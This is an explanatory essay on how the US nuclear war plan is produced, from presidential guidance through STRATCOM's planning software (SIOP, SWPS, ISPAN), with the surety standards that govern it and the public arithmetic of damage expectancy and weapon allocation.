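# Computer-assisted nuclear war planning and the path of targeting data into weapons

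## What are a nuclear war plan, targeting data and nuclear surety?

A nuclear war plan is a set of prepared options for using nuclear weapons. Each option specifies the targets, the missiles, submarines or aircraft that would deliver the weapons, and the timing. In the United States, the plan is prepared by US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska, that gives the President nuclear options and would carry out an order to use nuclear weapons. The plan was called the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) from 1960 to 2003, and computers have helped produce it from the start.

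Planning software is the set of programs that select targets, assign weapons and timing, or prepare data for weapons. It is separate from the software inside a weapon system, which guides the weapon and helps arm and release it. Targeting data pass from the planning software to the weapon system's software and specify where, when and how to deliver a weapon. Nuclear surety refers to the measures that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorized control.

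### The planning chain

Only the President can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and the President also issues the guidance that everyone else follows in planning for it. The planning then passes through the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, before it reaches STRATCOM. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a detailed, unclassified account of this chain in *Strategic Weapons* (2012). The report updates GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991), which describes how the SIOP came about. Pentagon officials told the auditors in 2012 that the process for developing the guidance had hardly changed since 1991.

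The President and the National Security Council define the purpose of nuclear weapons and the basic strategy for using them. Presidential guidance typically lists potential adversaries and the broad categories of target that US forces must "hold at risk" (be able to destroy). Individual sites are chosen later. The Secretary of Defense then expands on the guidance. The version in force in 2012 set policy for selecting targets and building different types of attack option, and specified how ready the missiles, submarines and bombers had to be.

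The Chairman's instructions begin to turn policy into terms that planners can calculate with. They set the limits on targeting, the time allowed for bringing forces up to alert, and the damage criteria, which define how much damage a nuclear blast must do to a target to put it out of action. *Nuclear Brief June 16, 2005* (2005) describes the instructions as a supplement to the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan, the document through which the Joint Staff assigns planning tasks to military commanders and apportions major forces among them. STRATCOM writes the war plan and sends the resulting data to the Joint Staff and the armed services for review. Civilian officials take part at several points, and officials told GAO that the President learns of significant changes.

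GAO acknowledged that this account is limited because the Pentagon did not give its auditors the key guidance documents or the war plan. The auditors relied on briefings and information papers that defense officials had prepared for them, and checked these against interviews. The outline of the chain is therefore well supported, but much less is public about how faithfully each level follows the guidance from the level above. Instructions at one level may not always keep up with changes above it. In 2012 the Chairman's instructions still dated from 2004, although the Secretary had issued new guidance in 2008. Joint Staff officials conceded that they should have updated the instructions, but they had waited first for a policy review and then for new presidential guidance.

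The work followed the same order in 2024. President Biden had issued new guidance when the Department of Defense sent Congress its *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), but the military instructions and updated plans were still to come. Mount and Kristensen (2024), in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*, count the new guidance as the fourth revision since the end of the Cold War. The guidance directed that the United States be able to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time and required every nuclear plan to comply with the law of armed conflict.

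The Pentagon intends to revise the guidance again to put more weight on tactical nuclear weapons and limited options, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary for policy, leads the review with Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, so the commander whose staff will write the plan is also helping to shape its guidance. Wilkins (2026) reported in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* that two Democratic senators urged the Pentagon on 24 November 2026 to "drop these plans immediately". If the change goes through, STRATCOM will have to work out new options, each of which will need targets, weapons and data.

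The Department of War and Secretary of War in newer US documents are the same department and office as the Department of Defense and Secretary of Defense in older ones.

### From target list to targeting data

STRATCOM's planners begin by searching a database from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency and listing the installations that national guidance requires them to hold at risk. For each target on the list, they choose an aimpoint, officially called a Designated Ground Zero, which is the location on which they centre the attack.

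The next step is weapon assignment, which GAO calls "allocation". Planners decide whether a land-based missile, a submarine-launched missile or a bomber will make the attack. They base this choice on national guidance, the target's characteristics, technical planning factors for the weapons and their own analysis. They then match warheads on particular sorties (single missions by one missile or aircraft) to particular targets. They also work out how to execute the attack both with the forces that are ready on an ordinary day and with "generated" forces, which commanders have brought up to alert.

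An attack option is a group of such strikes that the President can order as a whole, and each option needs its own execution plan. Policy determines the number of options. Presidential guidance in 2002 called for a plan structure that avoided an "all-or-nothing" response to a nuclear attack. Each option added for flexibility gives planners another combination of targets, weapons and timings to work through.

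Most of this planning happens long before any crisis. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, this lets planners analyse targets without time pressure and lets leaders respond quickly while keeping control centralised. The Pentagon calls this deliberate planning. The 2024 guidance also requires adaptive planning, in which STRATCOM builds or changes options during a crisis or conflict, for instance to strike a mobile or newly discovered target. A mistake in a deliberate plan may go undetected for years, but reviewers also have years to find it. Adaptive planning reduces both the time a mistake can do harm unnoticed and the time reviewers have to catch it.

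The Department of Defense told Congress that the United States targets no country day to day and instead relies on open-ocean targeting. A missile launched by accident with that setting would land in the ocean. The practice does not protect against a wrong aimpoint in an option the President has ordered, because by then the real target has replaced the ocean.

### Planning within nuclear command and control

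Planning is one of five functions of nuclear command and control, the exercise of presidential authority over nuclear operations. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) gives the official definitions. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events. Planning means developing and modifying plans for using nuclear weapons. Decision-making covers the review and consultation that precede an order. Force direction covers carrying out that order, including any decision to terminate an attack or disable a weapon. Force management means keeping the whole force trained, deployed and maintained.

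Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, separates these functions from the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people that serve them. Under this distinction, planning is a function, and a planning program is one means of performing it. The program has no part in force direction and cannot order a launch, but an order to execute a prepared option directs forces to strike the aimpoints that planners have already put into that option.

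Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, expect the five functions to blur in a crisis, when leaders must reconcile conflicting information under time pressure. They also describe the requirement that governs the whole system, usually shortened to "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order, and a weapon must never launch or detonate by accident or without the President's authority. A strike on the wrong place arguably fails the "always" half, because the forces did not do what the order was meant to achieve, but it does not breach the "never" half, since the President did give an order.

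### The four surety standards

Most of the "never" half rests on four standards in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014). In plain words, they call for measures to do the following:

1. Keep a weapon from producing a nuclear explosion if it is in an accident or if a crew has to jettison it.
2. Stop anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority.
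3. Stop a weapon from being prearmed, armed, launched or released inadvertently, in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones.
4. Keep nuclear weapons adequately secure.

Arming readies a weapon so that a signal from its fuze will operate the firing system, and prearming is an earlier step toward arming. Release is the separation of a bomb or missile from the aircraft that carries it. The Air Force calls a function that readies a nuclear weapon for use a "critical function". The manual's glossary defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not happen.

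The department sets numerical limits for some of these dangers. If the high explosive in a warhead detonates at any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT may not exceed one in a million. In normal storage and operation before launch, the probability that faulty components set off a warhead prematurely may not exceed one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime. These criteria address whether a weapon explodes when it should not, but not where it explodes.

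The four standards cover accidents, arming, launch, release and security, but they too omit the choice of target. The department's formal definition of surety is somewhat wider, since it also includes preventing any "degradation of weapon effectiveness" on the way from stockpile to target. That phrase could be used to argue that surety covers targeting errors, but the argument would be weak, because a weapon that detonates at full yield in the wrong place has lost none of its effectiveness as a weapon. The services can go further in their own rules, and the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) extends protection to targeting data inside the weapon system.

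Certification and two-person control are two of the measures that put the standards into practice. Certification is the responsible military department's official finding that equipment, software, procedures, people, facilities and organizations can safely do their assigned nuclear work. For a weapon system, the process must ensure that the equipment does not expose the weapon to abnormal conditions, send it unintended signals or help anyone send it unauthorized ones. An independent analysis comes before the decision, and a significant modification requires a new certification.

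Two-person control means that no one may be alone with a nuclear weapon or with designated components. The Department of Defense requires at least two authorized people at any operation with a weapon unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Both must know the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorized step.

### A wrong location, correctly loaded

An invented example shows where these protections stop. Suppose an intelligence database lists a command bunker at 50 degrees north. The analyst who entered it swapped the last two digits of the longitude, typing .31 instead of .13. At that latitude, the error moves the point about 13 kilometres, into a town.

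STRATCOM's planners select the record. Their software derives an aimpoint from it and assigns a missile, and the reviewers find no error because every later document agrees with the first. Two officers load the data, each watching the other, and a check confirms that the missile's data match the plan. Later the President gives a valid order. The missile launches, and the warhead arms when it should and detonates almost exactly on the loaded aimpoint, destroying the town but not the bunker.

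None of the four standards has failed. There was no accident, the launch had presidential authority, nothing armed inadvertently and no unauthorized person gained access to the weapon. Two-person control also worked, since each officer would have noticed a wrong step by the other and neither took one. The second standard was met because the President authorized the acts it covers, which are prearming, arming, launching and releasing the weapon. One could still object that the President authorized an attack on a bunker and not on the town, which is a serious moral point but does not affect whether this standard was met.

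A fault in the planning software could have shifted a correct coordinate by the same 13 kilometres as the analyst's slip, with the same result. The weapon's own software must pass nuclear safety certification because a fault there could arm or launch the weapon unintentionally. A fault in the planning software cannot do that, but it can send a weapon that the President meant to use to an unintended place. Whether the planning software should meet the same standard depends on how much it actually determines, and on who could still catch an error before the data reach the weapon.

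## How did computers come to produce the US nuclear war plan?

The officers who wrote the first integrated war plan in 1960 stressed how much of it computers had calculated, but the President's science adviser found that they had redone two important parts using their own judgment. By the late 1970s, computers did nearly all the calculations. By the 1990s, planners had a separate program for almost every step from the aimpoint list to the timing of each strike.

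### From rival plans to one staff

Until 1960 each major command planned its own nuclear attacks. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles from Omaha, but commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific had nuclear weapons too. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for President Kennedy, a March 1960 analysis showed that SAC planned to strike about half of the scheduled targets and the other commanders the rest. Often more than one commander was interested in the same target. The chiefs had tried to keep the plans from conflicting by holding worldwide conferences and setting up coordination centres in England and Hawaii, but by 1960 they accepted that this was not working well enough.

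Polaris, the Navy's new missile submarine, made the dispute urgent. The Air Force wanted SAC to control the submarines, but the Navy and Army objected. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) recalls proposing a compromise as an Air Force colonel. The Navy would keep its submarines, but officers from all the services would write a single plan in Omaha under SAC's commander. Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates backed this approach and in August 1960 created the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff (JSTPS), which wrote the SIOP until 1992.

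SAC's experience with computers helped bring the staff to Omaha. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff's history for 1972–73 gives only one reason for the choice, that SAC had the most experience in both target planning and computer support. The next history (Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, 1977) repeats this explanation. However, SAC's own historians prepared these volumes, and Kent's account suggests that the location was also part of the political bargain.

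The new staff wrote SIOP-62, the plan for fiscal year 1962, in about four months. They started with the Bombing Encyclopedia, a list of more than 80,000 potential targets, and narrowed it to 3,729 installations. Because one weapon can destroy several neighbouring installations, 1,060 aimpoints covered all 3,729. In *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, a guide to the declassified records, Burr (2007) notes that the staff's own history gives 1,043 aimpoints. The staff kept amending the plan after its approval, which may account for the difference. With enough warning to ready every force, the United States would have launched 2,244 missiles and aircraft carrying 3,267 weapons under the plan.

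The services disagreed about much of the arithmetic behind these assignments, including how many bombers would get past Soviet defences, how far bad weather would hamper carrier aircraft and how hard Soviet factories were to destroy. Kent treated these disagreements as a debate about the plan's likely results, and defined the plan itself as only the assignment of weapons to aimpoints. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander and the first director of the JSTPS, accepted the few changes to assignments that Navy and Army officers proposed. He could then tell Gates that nobody disputed the plan, and Gates approved it in December 1960.

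The argument was politically effective, but the separation was partly artificial. Planners assigned more weapons to a target until the calculated chance of delivering at least one reached the level they wanted. A service that disputed the estimate of bomber losses was therefore disputing how many weapons the target should receive.

### Kistiakowsky's review of the machine calculations

President Eisenhower told his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to report on how the staff drew up its target list and plan. Kistiakowsky and two associates examined the staff's methods in November 1960, before the plan had final approval, working from three days of briefings. Kistiakowsky (1960), in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, called the plan the best that could be expected under the circumstances and advised putting it into effect. He also wanted a review of the procedures to begin at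 once, before the staff wrote another plan.

The briefers had emphasised that their procedure was objective. They assigned points to targets for their military worth and ran machine calculations based on the points. Kistiakowsky traced the procedure and found "so many consecutive steps involving judgment" that the points and the calculations seemed to him "of very secondary importance".

Where urban and military targets lay close together, the staff used computers to find the aimpoint that would do the most damage to the whole group. Kistiakowsky called such calculations "quasi-objective machine operations". He did not define the phrase in the declassified text, but his wider criticism suggests he meant that the exact aimpoint a computer calculated still depended on values people had already chosen.

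The staff then assigned forces to the aimpoints, using what he called "a complex procedure, the logic of which is not wholly clear". In the next declassified passage, he concluded that the staff had run two very important aspects of the plan through the machines but had then redone them by judgment, "so that the machine calculations are in effect not used". The government still withholds the text on either side of this remark, so nobody outside can be certain which two aspects he meant. Weapon assignment is a likely candidate, because the remark follows his account of how the staff assigned forces.

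He thought some uses of the computers might be unsound, but he did not expect grave consequences yet, because the plan assumed so many weapons that a poor calculation would hardly reduce the expected damage. The danger would come when the staff planned for a smaller force, such as whatever survived a surprise attack. Inefficient assignments would then waste scarce weapons and make the force look weaker than it was, producing false "evidence" that the United States needed more weapons.

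As a remedy, Kistiakowsky wanted the staff to improve its programming, bring in the most competent people available and use mathematics more effectively. His review is strong evidence that people were overriding the machines in 1960, but weaker evidence about the quality of the programs, since he based it on briefings.

He gave Eisenhower four reasons for a review, but only the one about computers is public. The other three are probably the doubts that Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) lists, about the damage criteria, the plan's concentration on enemy military forces, and the decision to commit follow-on forces when the first strikes alone would do such extensive damage.

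### SIOP-63: tapes, cards and timing sheets

The planners had designed SIOP-62 to be executed as a whole. It contained 14 options when the chiefs briefed Kennedy, but these differed mainly in how many hours were available for preparation. The chiefs told him there was "no effective mechanism for rapid rework of the plan" once he had given the order.

Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, wanted choices about what to attack. The guidance for the next plan, SIOP-63, reached Omaha on 30 October 1961 and divided the targets into three tasks. Task I covered Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces, Task II other military forces outside major cities, and Task III military forces, industry and government controls in urban areas. The chiefs combined these into five attack options, two for striking first and three for responding to warning of an attack. The President could also spare China or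 any of the Soviet Union's allies.

The staff used computers from the start. They built a target database on computer tape from an inventory of about 12,000 installations and weighed the value of each entry. A computer grouped neighbouring installations into "target islands" and found the smallest number of aimpoints that would meet the damage criteria. The staff tentatively assigned a weapon to each aimpoint and analysed the effects, taking account of nearby cities and fallout on friendly countries.

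Planners matched real forces to those aimpoints between 10 January and 19 April 1962. For each sortie, they picked an aimpoint from a priority list, studied the defences on the way and sketched a route. They then lowered their estimate of the sortie's chance of success to allow for failures and losses. If the estimate was too low, they tried to improve the flight, and if that did not help, they gave the aimpoint to another sortie. SAC's history mentions no computer in its account of this step. A committee of officers set the probabilities that planners used, such as the reliability of each weapon system and its chance of penetrating enemy defences.

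The results went onto machine-processed cards. An "X card" held the weapon type, delivery tactics and targeting information for a sortie, and a "Y card" held its route and times. The staff sent the cards to the commands that owned the aircraft and missiles, which used them to write detailed flight plans. When the data came back in late May, the staff checked them and ran them through a computer to find and resolve timing conflicts, because one weapon's explosion could destroy another bomber or missile on its way in. The staff then used the resolved times to prepare a strike timing sheet for every sortie. Burr suggests that the earlier SIOP-62 was essentially a stack of such sheets.

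More options meant much more work. Commanders had committed 1,712 aircraft to SIOP-63, and the same aircraft might have a different target under each option. The plan offered as many as 4,000 courses of action. It took about eight months to prepare, twice as long as SIOP-62. The staff had no more than its authorised 186 people, so they worked longer days. SIOP-63 took effect on 1 August 1962 and was in force during the Cuban missile crisis that October.

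The staff also tried to test its plans by computer. In December 1960 Power ordered two kinds of war game for SIOP-62: a hand game between opposing teams, and a computer simulation using a mathematical model with random play. In August 1961 he learned that the Navy had run its own game of the plan with civilian organisations. He feared this had exposed the plan's secrets, so he stopped all the hand games in Omaha and had the material destroyed. The Joint Chiefs later barred civilian contractors from war games of current plans.

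The computer work continued in a reduced form. Analysts used it to examine how many US weapons would be lost before launch with one-third or one-half of the force on alert. In the model, enemy attack was the most important cause of losses, and a larger alert force launched more weapons. The analysts warned against relying on specific loss figures because the model used broad assumptions.

### The 1970s: more options and bigger machines

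Forces and targets soon changed too often for an annual plan. From fiscal year 1967 the staff revised the SIOP every six months. Each revision took 15 to 18 months to prepare, so the staff always had several under way. Planners had to follow the steps in a fixed order and finish, or nearly finish, each one before starting the next. The schedule also had to include computer time to check the accuracy of the first calculations.

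President Richard Nixon also asked for more choice. In 1970 he publicly questioned whether a president under nuclear attack should have only "the single option of ordering the mass destruction of enemy civilians". He signed new guidance in January 1974, and the staff began formal work on SIOP-5 that July. To free people and computer time, the staff extended the existing plan instead of fully revising it. The staff's history compares this to patching an inner tube, where one patch would do the job but too many would weaken the tube.

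SIOP-5 took effect on 1 January 1976. In *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff*, an official account of 1975 to 1978, Hopkins used the growth of the computers to measure how complex the plan had become. He explained that he could do so because "computers performed virtually all of the calculations used in SIOP planning".

A system called PACER maintained the database of installations from which the staff chose targets. A second system, STAMPS, supported target development, missile planning and analysis of the war plan. SIOP-5 required several times the initial capacity of STAMPS. The staff replaced an IBM 360/50 with a larger 370/158 in 1974, just before the main planning effort, but still had to borrow time on an IBM 360/85. SAC's computer specialists wanted to add two even larger machines but could get only one during those years. Aircraft planning moved from an obsolete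 system to a Honeywell 6070.

SAC also completely redesigned its aircraft planning software for Revision B of SIOP-5, which took effect in October 1977. Twelve to 15 people worked on it full time, starting 18 months before the revision was due. Planners could now use the software interactively, which helped them cope with a more intricate plan.

Staff still had to carry output from one computer to another, which took time and labour. On STAMPS, planners at terminals competed with long batch jobs for the same processor, a problem that required "substantial human intervention". The targeting directorate expected to need three to five times as much capacity for moving data between 1978 and 1982.

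By 1976 the staff's leaders worried whether they could develop and maintain future plans with the resources they expected to have. They set up a team of analysts to document the whole planning process, including which procedures were manual and which automated. In July 1976, sixteen years after Kistiakowsky had asked for better programming, the staff also created a single division to manage its planning programs. The division coordinated changes to the software, ran or monitored tests of whether the programs worked together, and dealt with outside developers, including the Naval Surface Weapons Center.

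Hopkins's "virtually all" refers to calculations, which were only part of planning. People still set the inputs, interpreted the guidance, and war-gamed each plan. The war games came only after a plan had taken effect. The staff briefed the Joint Chiefs on the SIOP-5 war game in August 1976, when the plan had been in force for seven months, so a flaw that only the game could reveal would have been in the live plan until then.

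### The Strategic War Planning System

When U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) took over the war plan in 1992, it inherited the Strategic War Planning System (SWPS), a collection of programs and databases that dated from the 1960s. STRATCOM's *Operational Requirements Documents for USSTRATCOM Strategic War Planning System* (1994) put the system's size at about 20 million lines of code. The main planning programs shared an IBM mainframe, and the database had 24 separate components. STRATCOM's *J5 Warfighting Vision* (1996), a note for a meeting with industry, described the old architecture as "redundant, inconsistent and out-dated".

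By 1994 the software covered steps that officers had worked through one sortie at a time in 1962. Planners used one program to develop the aimpoint list and another, Automated SIOP Allocation, to assign weapons. Other programs planned missile attacks, routed aircraft and resolved timing conflicts. An internal study had concluded that the main tools would be adequate if STRATCOM improved them, so the command chose to modernise the system in stages.

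The study also changed how STRATCOM intended to write the plan. Under the "Living SIOP", planners would make small target changes as routine maintenance and redo the full plan only for major changes in guidance. They would carry over a "stable nucleus" of weapon assignments that historically changed little from one plan to the next. This saves a great deal of work, but a mistake in an old assignment could pass from plan to plan unless someone reviewed that assignment separately.

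STRATCOM also wanted to plan faster, because after the Cold War it expected more mobile targets and requests for small options anywhere in the world. The 1994 requirements called for software that could handle last-minute changes in national guidance. According to the requirements, planners in a fast-changing situation would also have to use the tools in ways the original designers "may not have envisioned". STRATCOM therefore wanted rules that its planners could change themselves, where practicable, instead of guidance written permanently into the code.

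STRATCOM set no numerical target for the quality of the new software's plans. It assumed they would be at least as good as existing ones on measures such as damage expectancy, the estimated probability that a target suffers the required damage. But those measures also depended on forces, threats and guidance, which the software did not control. The command's planners and analysts would therefore use historical data to judge whether the results were good enough. In 1960, Kistiakowsky had found human judgment within the calculations themselves.

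DOT&E's *Strategic War Planning System (SWPS)*, a 1998 progress report from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, put the cost of modernising the system at $188 million. More than 100 STRATCOM staff had managed the work since 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The programs were moving from the mainframe to networked workstations. STRATCOM wanted to cut the time needed to develop and implement a SIOP from 18 months to 6, and to produce limited options in as little as 24 hours. The 24-hour figure may leave out part of the process, because STRATCOM's 1994 requirements measured adaptive planning only until planners had completed an option, before anyone approved it or sent it to the forces.

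The Air Force tested the new missile-planning software in July 1997. The testers mainly measured planning time and the percentage of "field aborts", cases in which a weapon's fire-control system rejects data from headquarters as infeasible. They found no major problems, and users considered the software a significant improvement. Its shortcomings were mostly in producing documents, reducing errors and complexity, and its own documentation. Neither main measure would have revealed a wrong aimpoint if the missile could reach it.

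### ISPAN and the limits of the public record

By 2004 SWPS had become the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN), the system STRATCOM uses today. In 2003 the government had given STRATCOM responsibility for global strike, missile defence and information operations, so its planning system had to handle conventional and "non-kinetic" attacks as well as nuclear ones. According to *Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN)*, a Pentagon test report from that time, STRATCOM planned to install new software about every six months while still producing the nuclear plan. Testers therefore had to check that each upgrade's new functions worked and that the existing ones still did. To keep to the schedule, they joined STRATCOM's own development and evaluation organisation.

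Later test reports under the same title show mixed results. STRATCOM fielded two upgrades to the Mission Planning and Analysis System, the part of ISPAN that plans for nuclear forces, after tests that DOT&E considered adequate. But STRATCOM also tried a separate system for collaborative planning in a March 2007 exercise, and DOT&E judged it neither effective nor suitable for operations. A September 2008 test of ISPAN revealed weaknesses in information security, which DOT&E recommended that STRATCOM correct or mitigate before fielding the software.

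ISPAN is now a group of connected systems at several levels of classification. As DOT&E explained in its account of a 2012 test, the Mission Planning and Analysis System does the planning and analysis for all US strategic nuclear forces and also prepares plans for some conventional ones. Welsh (2014) reported in *Battle management working to improve nuclear scenario planning* that a significant upgrade was under way, meant partly to shorten planning in a crisis. Air Force plans for fiscal year 2018 already included the next upgrade.

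Less information is public about the periods when software mattered more. Burr wrote in 2007 that the government had never declassified a SIOP. The histories of the 1970s name the computers, but most of the targeting information is withheld. The 1994 requirements are now largely public, but they omit how much of the time the planning computers had to be available. GAO reported in 2012 that the plan's structure and number of targets had changed since 1991, but it did not publish the number.

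The public test reports on ISPAN deal mainly with whether the software works, how quickly STRATCOM can install it and how secure it is. The government has not made public how ISPAN chooses a weapon for a target, or how often planners overrule that choice. Kistiakowsky's memorandum, even with its deletions, reveals more about how weapons were chosen for targets in the 1960 plan than anything the government has released reveals about the present one.

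## What does planning software calculate?

The general arithmetic of nuclear planning is largely public, although ISPAN's own methods are not. The four main steps are placing aimpoints, estimating damage, assigning weapons and timing the strikes.

In *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*, McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues (2001) reproduced much of this calculation for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. They used personal computers, commercial mapping software and unclassified data on weapons, targets, population and weather. Their results only approximate those of the official plan because the real target list and damage requirements remained secret.

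### Grouping installations under aimpoints

By 2001 US intelligence agencies had listed 150,000 to 160,000 military targets worldwide, according to McKinzie and colleagues. War planners selected far fewer, about 16,000 installations in 1985 and 12,500 at the end of the Cold War. McKinzie and colleagues' sources put the number at about 2,500 after President Clinton issued new guidance in 1997, about 2,000 of them in Russia.

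Mathematicians call the search for the smallest set of aimpoints that reaches every installation a covering problem.

By the end of the Cold War, the software also had to keep yields (explosive power) down. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Targeting Process* (1991) describes a computer model that placed aimpoints where the lowest-yield weapon could do the required damage. Planners considered the damage criteria, the weapon's yield, accuracy and height of burst, and each installation's location and hardness (resistance to nuclear effects).

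Using fewer aimpoints conflicts with using lower yields. A high-yield weapon can damage more installations from one aimpoint, but it also does more damage to the area around them. Planning guidance limits that surrounding damage, and Pentagon officials told GAO that the limits could keep a strategically important installation out of an attack option.

### Damage expectancy

Planners measure the likely result of a strike by its damage expectancy, which is the product of four probabilities:

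damage expectancy = survival before launch × reliability × penetration of defences × damage on arrival

Survival before launch is the chance that an enemy attack does not destroy the missile or aircraft before it leaves. Reliability is the chance that the weapon system works as planned, and penetration is the chance that enemy defences do not stop it. Together these three make up the probability of arrival. Damage on arrival is the chance that the explosion does at least the specified damage to the target.

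A damage expectancy of 60 per cent means a 60 per cent chance of damaging a target to the level set in the guidance. GAO explains that in the other 40 per cent of cases, the damage could fall just short of that level or there could be none.

GAO also found that planners tended to estimate conservatively to be sure of meeting their objectives. Because the factors multiply, small amounts of caution compound. If the true value of all four factors is 0.95, one weapon has a damage expectancy of 0.81, and two independent weapons reach 0.97. A cautious planner who enters 0.90 for each factor gets 0.66 for one weapon and 0.88 for two. If the requirement is 0.90, that planner will add an unnecessary third weapon.

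Some of the factors that a planning program multiplies were negotiated rather than measured. SAC's history of SIOP-63 records a dispute over bombers crossing areas where the defences were unknown. SAC wanted to assume a 1 per cent loss for every 100 nautical miles, while the Atlantic and Pacific commands wanted no allowance at all. General Power settled on 1 per cent for every 200 nautical miles, up to a maximum of 10 per cent for any sortie. For dud bombs, a committee recommended 2 per cent, but Power chose 5 per cent to allow for crew mistakes.

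### Damage on arrival

The textbook formula for damage on arrival uses two distances. The lethal radius (R) is the distance within which the explosion does the required damage. The circular error probable (CEP) is the radius of the circle around the aimpoint within which half the weapons fall.

damage on arrival = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

*Notes on Firing Theory*, a text from the Naval Postgraduate School, gives this formula for misses that follow a circular normal distribution, a two-dimensional bell curve. The chance of landing within a distance R of the aimpoint is then 1 − e^(−R²/2σ²), where σ measures the spread of the misses. Half the weapons land within one CEP of the aimpoint, so the CEP equals 1.1774σ. Writing σ in terms of the CEP gives the version with 0.5, 1 − 0.5^(R²/CEP²).

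The formula gives 0.5 if R equals the CEP and 0.94 if R is twice the CEP. Lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of yield, so doubling it takes about eight times the yield. Halving the CEP has the same effect on the result as doubling the radius.

The calculated chance of damage therefore depends heavily on the estimate of accuracy. The SIOP-63 planners proposed CEPs ranging from 600 to 3,000 feet for certain all-weather aircraft. Against a target with a lethal radius of 3,000 feet, a CEP of 3,000 feet gives a 50 per cent chance of damage, while a CEP of 600 feet gives near certainty. Power accepted the figures proposed by the commands that flew the aircraft.

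The formula treats damage as certain inside R and impossible outside it, whereas real targeting tools use a graded curve. *A Random Variable Approach to Nuclear Targeting and Survivability* (Undem, 2000) describes a lognormal curve along which the chance of damage falls with distance. *Damage Probability Computer for Point Targets with P and Q Vulnerability Numbers* (Kephart, 1977) presented a circular slide rule for doing this type of calculation by hand. The user entered the yield, the CEP and a vulnerability number, which is a code for the target's hardness. The slide rule had one damage curve for targets sensitive to the blast's overpressure and another for targets sensitive to its dynamic pressure, the force of the moving air, but none for fire. *Notes on Firing Theory* points out that people also use the formula where it is only approximate, for example when weapons miss by much more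 along their line of flight than across it.

The formula applies to a weapon aimed directly at its target, so shared aimpoints need a further correction. Suppose two installations are 400 metres apart, R is 300 metres and the CEP is 200 metres. A weapon aimed at one installation has a 0.79 chance of damaging it, while a weapon aimed midway between them has a chance of about 0.58 against each. Sharing the aimpoint does more damage per weapon but leaves each installation more likely to survive than aiming a separate weapon at each, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the damage requirement.

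### How one database entry changes the number of weapons

Suppose planners need a damage expectancy of 0.9 against a bunker. R is again 300 metres and the CEP 200 metres, and the three arrival factors multiply to 0.9. The probability of damage on arrival is 1 − 0.5^2.25, or 0.79, so one weapon has a damage expectancy of 0.79 × 0.9, or 0.71, and fails 29 per cent of the time. If two weapons succeed or fail independently, both fail about 8 per cent of the time. Two weapons therefore give a damage expectancy of 0.92, which meets the requirement.

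If an analyst changes the bunker's hardness in the database and R falls to 200 metres, the probability of damage on arrival drops to 0.5. One weapon's damage expectancy drops to 0.45, so the bunker now needs four weapons.

| Weapons assigned | Damage expectancy, R = 300 m | Damage expectancy, R = 200 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

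If the new entry is right, the original two weapons would have failed 30 per cent of the time. If it is wrong, the plan wastes two weapons and adds two nuclear explosions that were not needed to meet the requirement.

The order of the arithmetic also matters. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intel Targeting Guide* warns analysts not to combine several weapons' damage probabilities before applying the probability of arrival just once. In the example, that method gives a result of 0.86 for two weapons, and the result would never reach 0.9 however many weapons were added.

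Yet the forbidden method would be nearly right for two warheads on the same missile, because a failed launch loses both. The assumption that weapons fail independently is more realistic when they come from different delivery systems, and GAO reports that planners could assign such a mix to a high-priority target. Mixing weapons does not correct for a wrong hardness figure, because the estimate for every weapon depends on that figure.

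### Assigning weapons as an optimization problem

A real plan has many aimpoints and several types of weapon, with a limited number of each type. Assigning weapons to aimpoints is a constrained optimization problem, which means finding the best result within set limits. Planners might seek the most valuable set of targets that the available force can destroy, or the smallest force that meets every damage requirement. *The Theoretical Basis of the Code 50 Nuclear Exchange Model* (Hillerman, 1971) sets out the mathematics of one such program, a war game that combined weapon allocation with models of damage and of missile and bomber penetration.

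Logarithms simplify the search for the smallest force. A target's overall chance of escaping the required damage is the product of its chances against each independent weapon, so the logarithms of those chances add up. A required damage probability of 0.9 leaves a 0.1 chance of escape, which corresponds to a total of 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 0.1 with its sign reversed). In the bunker example, each weapon contributes 1.24 toward that total when R is 300 metres, so two are enough. When R is 200 metres, each contributes 0.60, so four are needed. The computer has to find the smallest combination of weapons that reaches the required total at every aimpoint.

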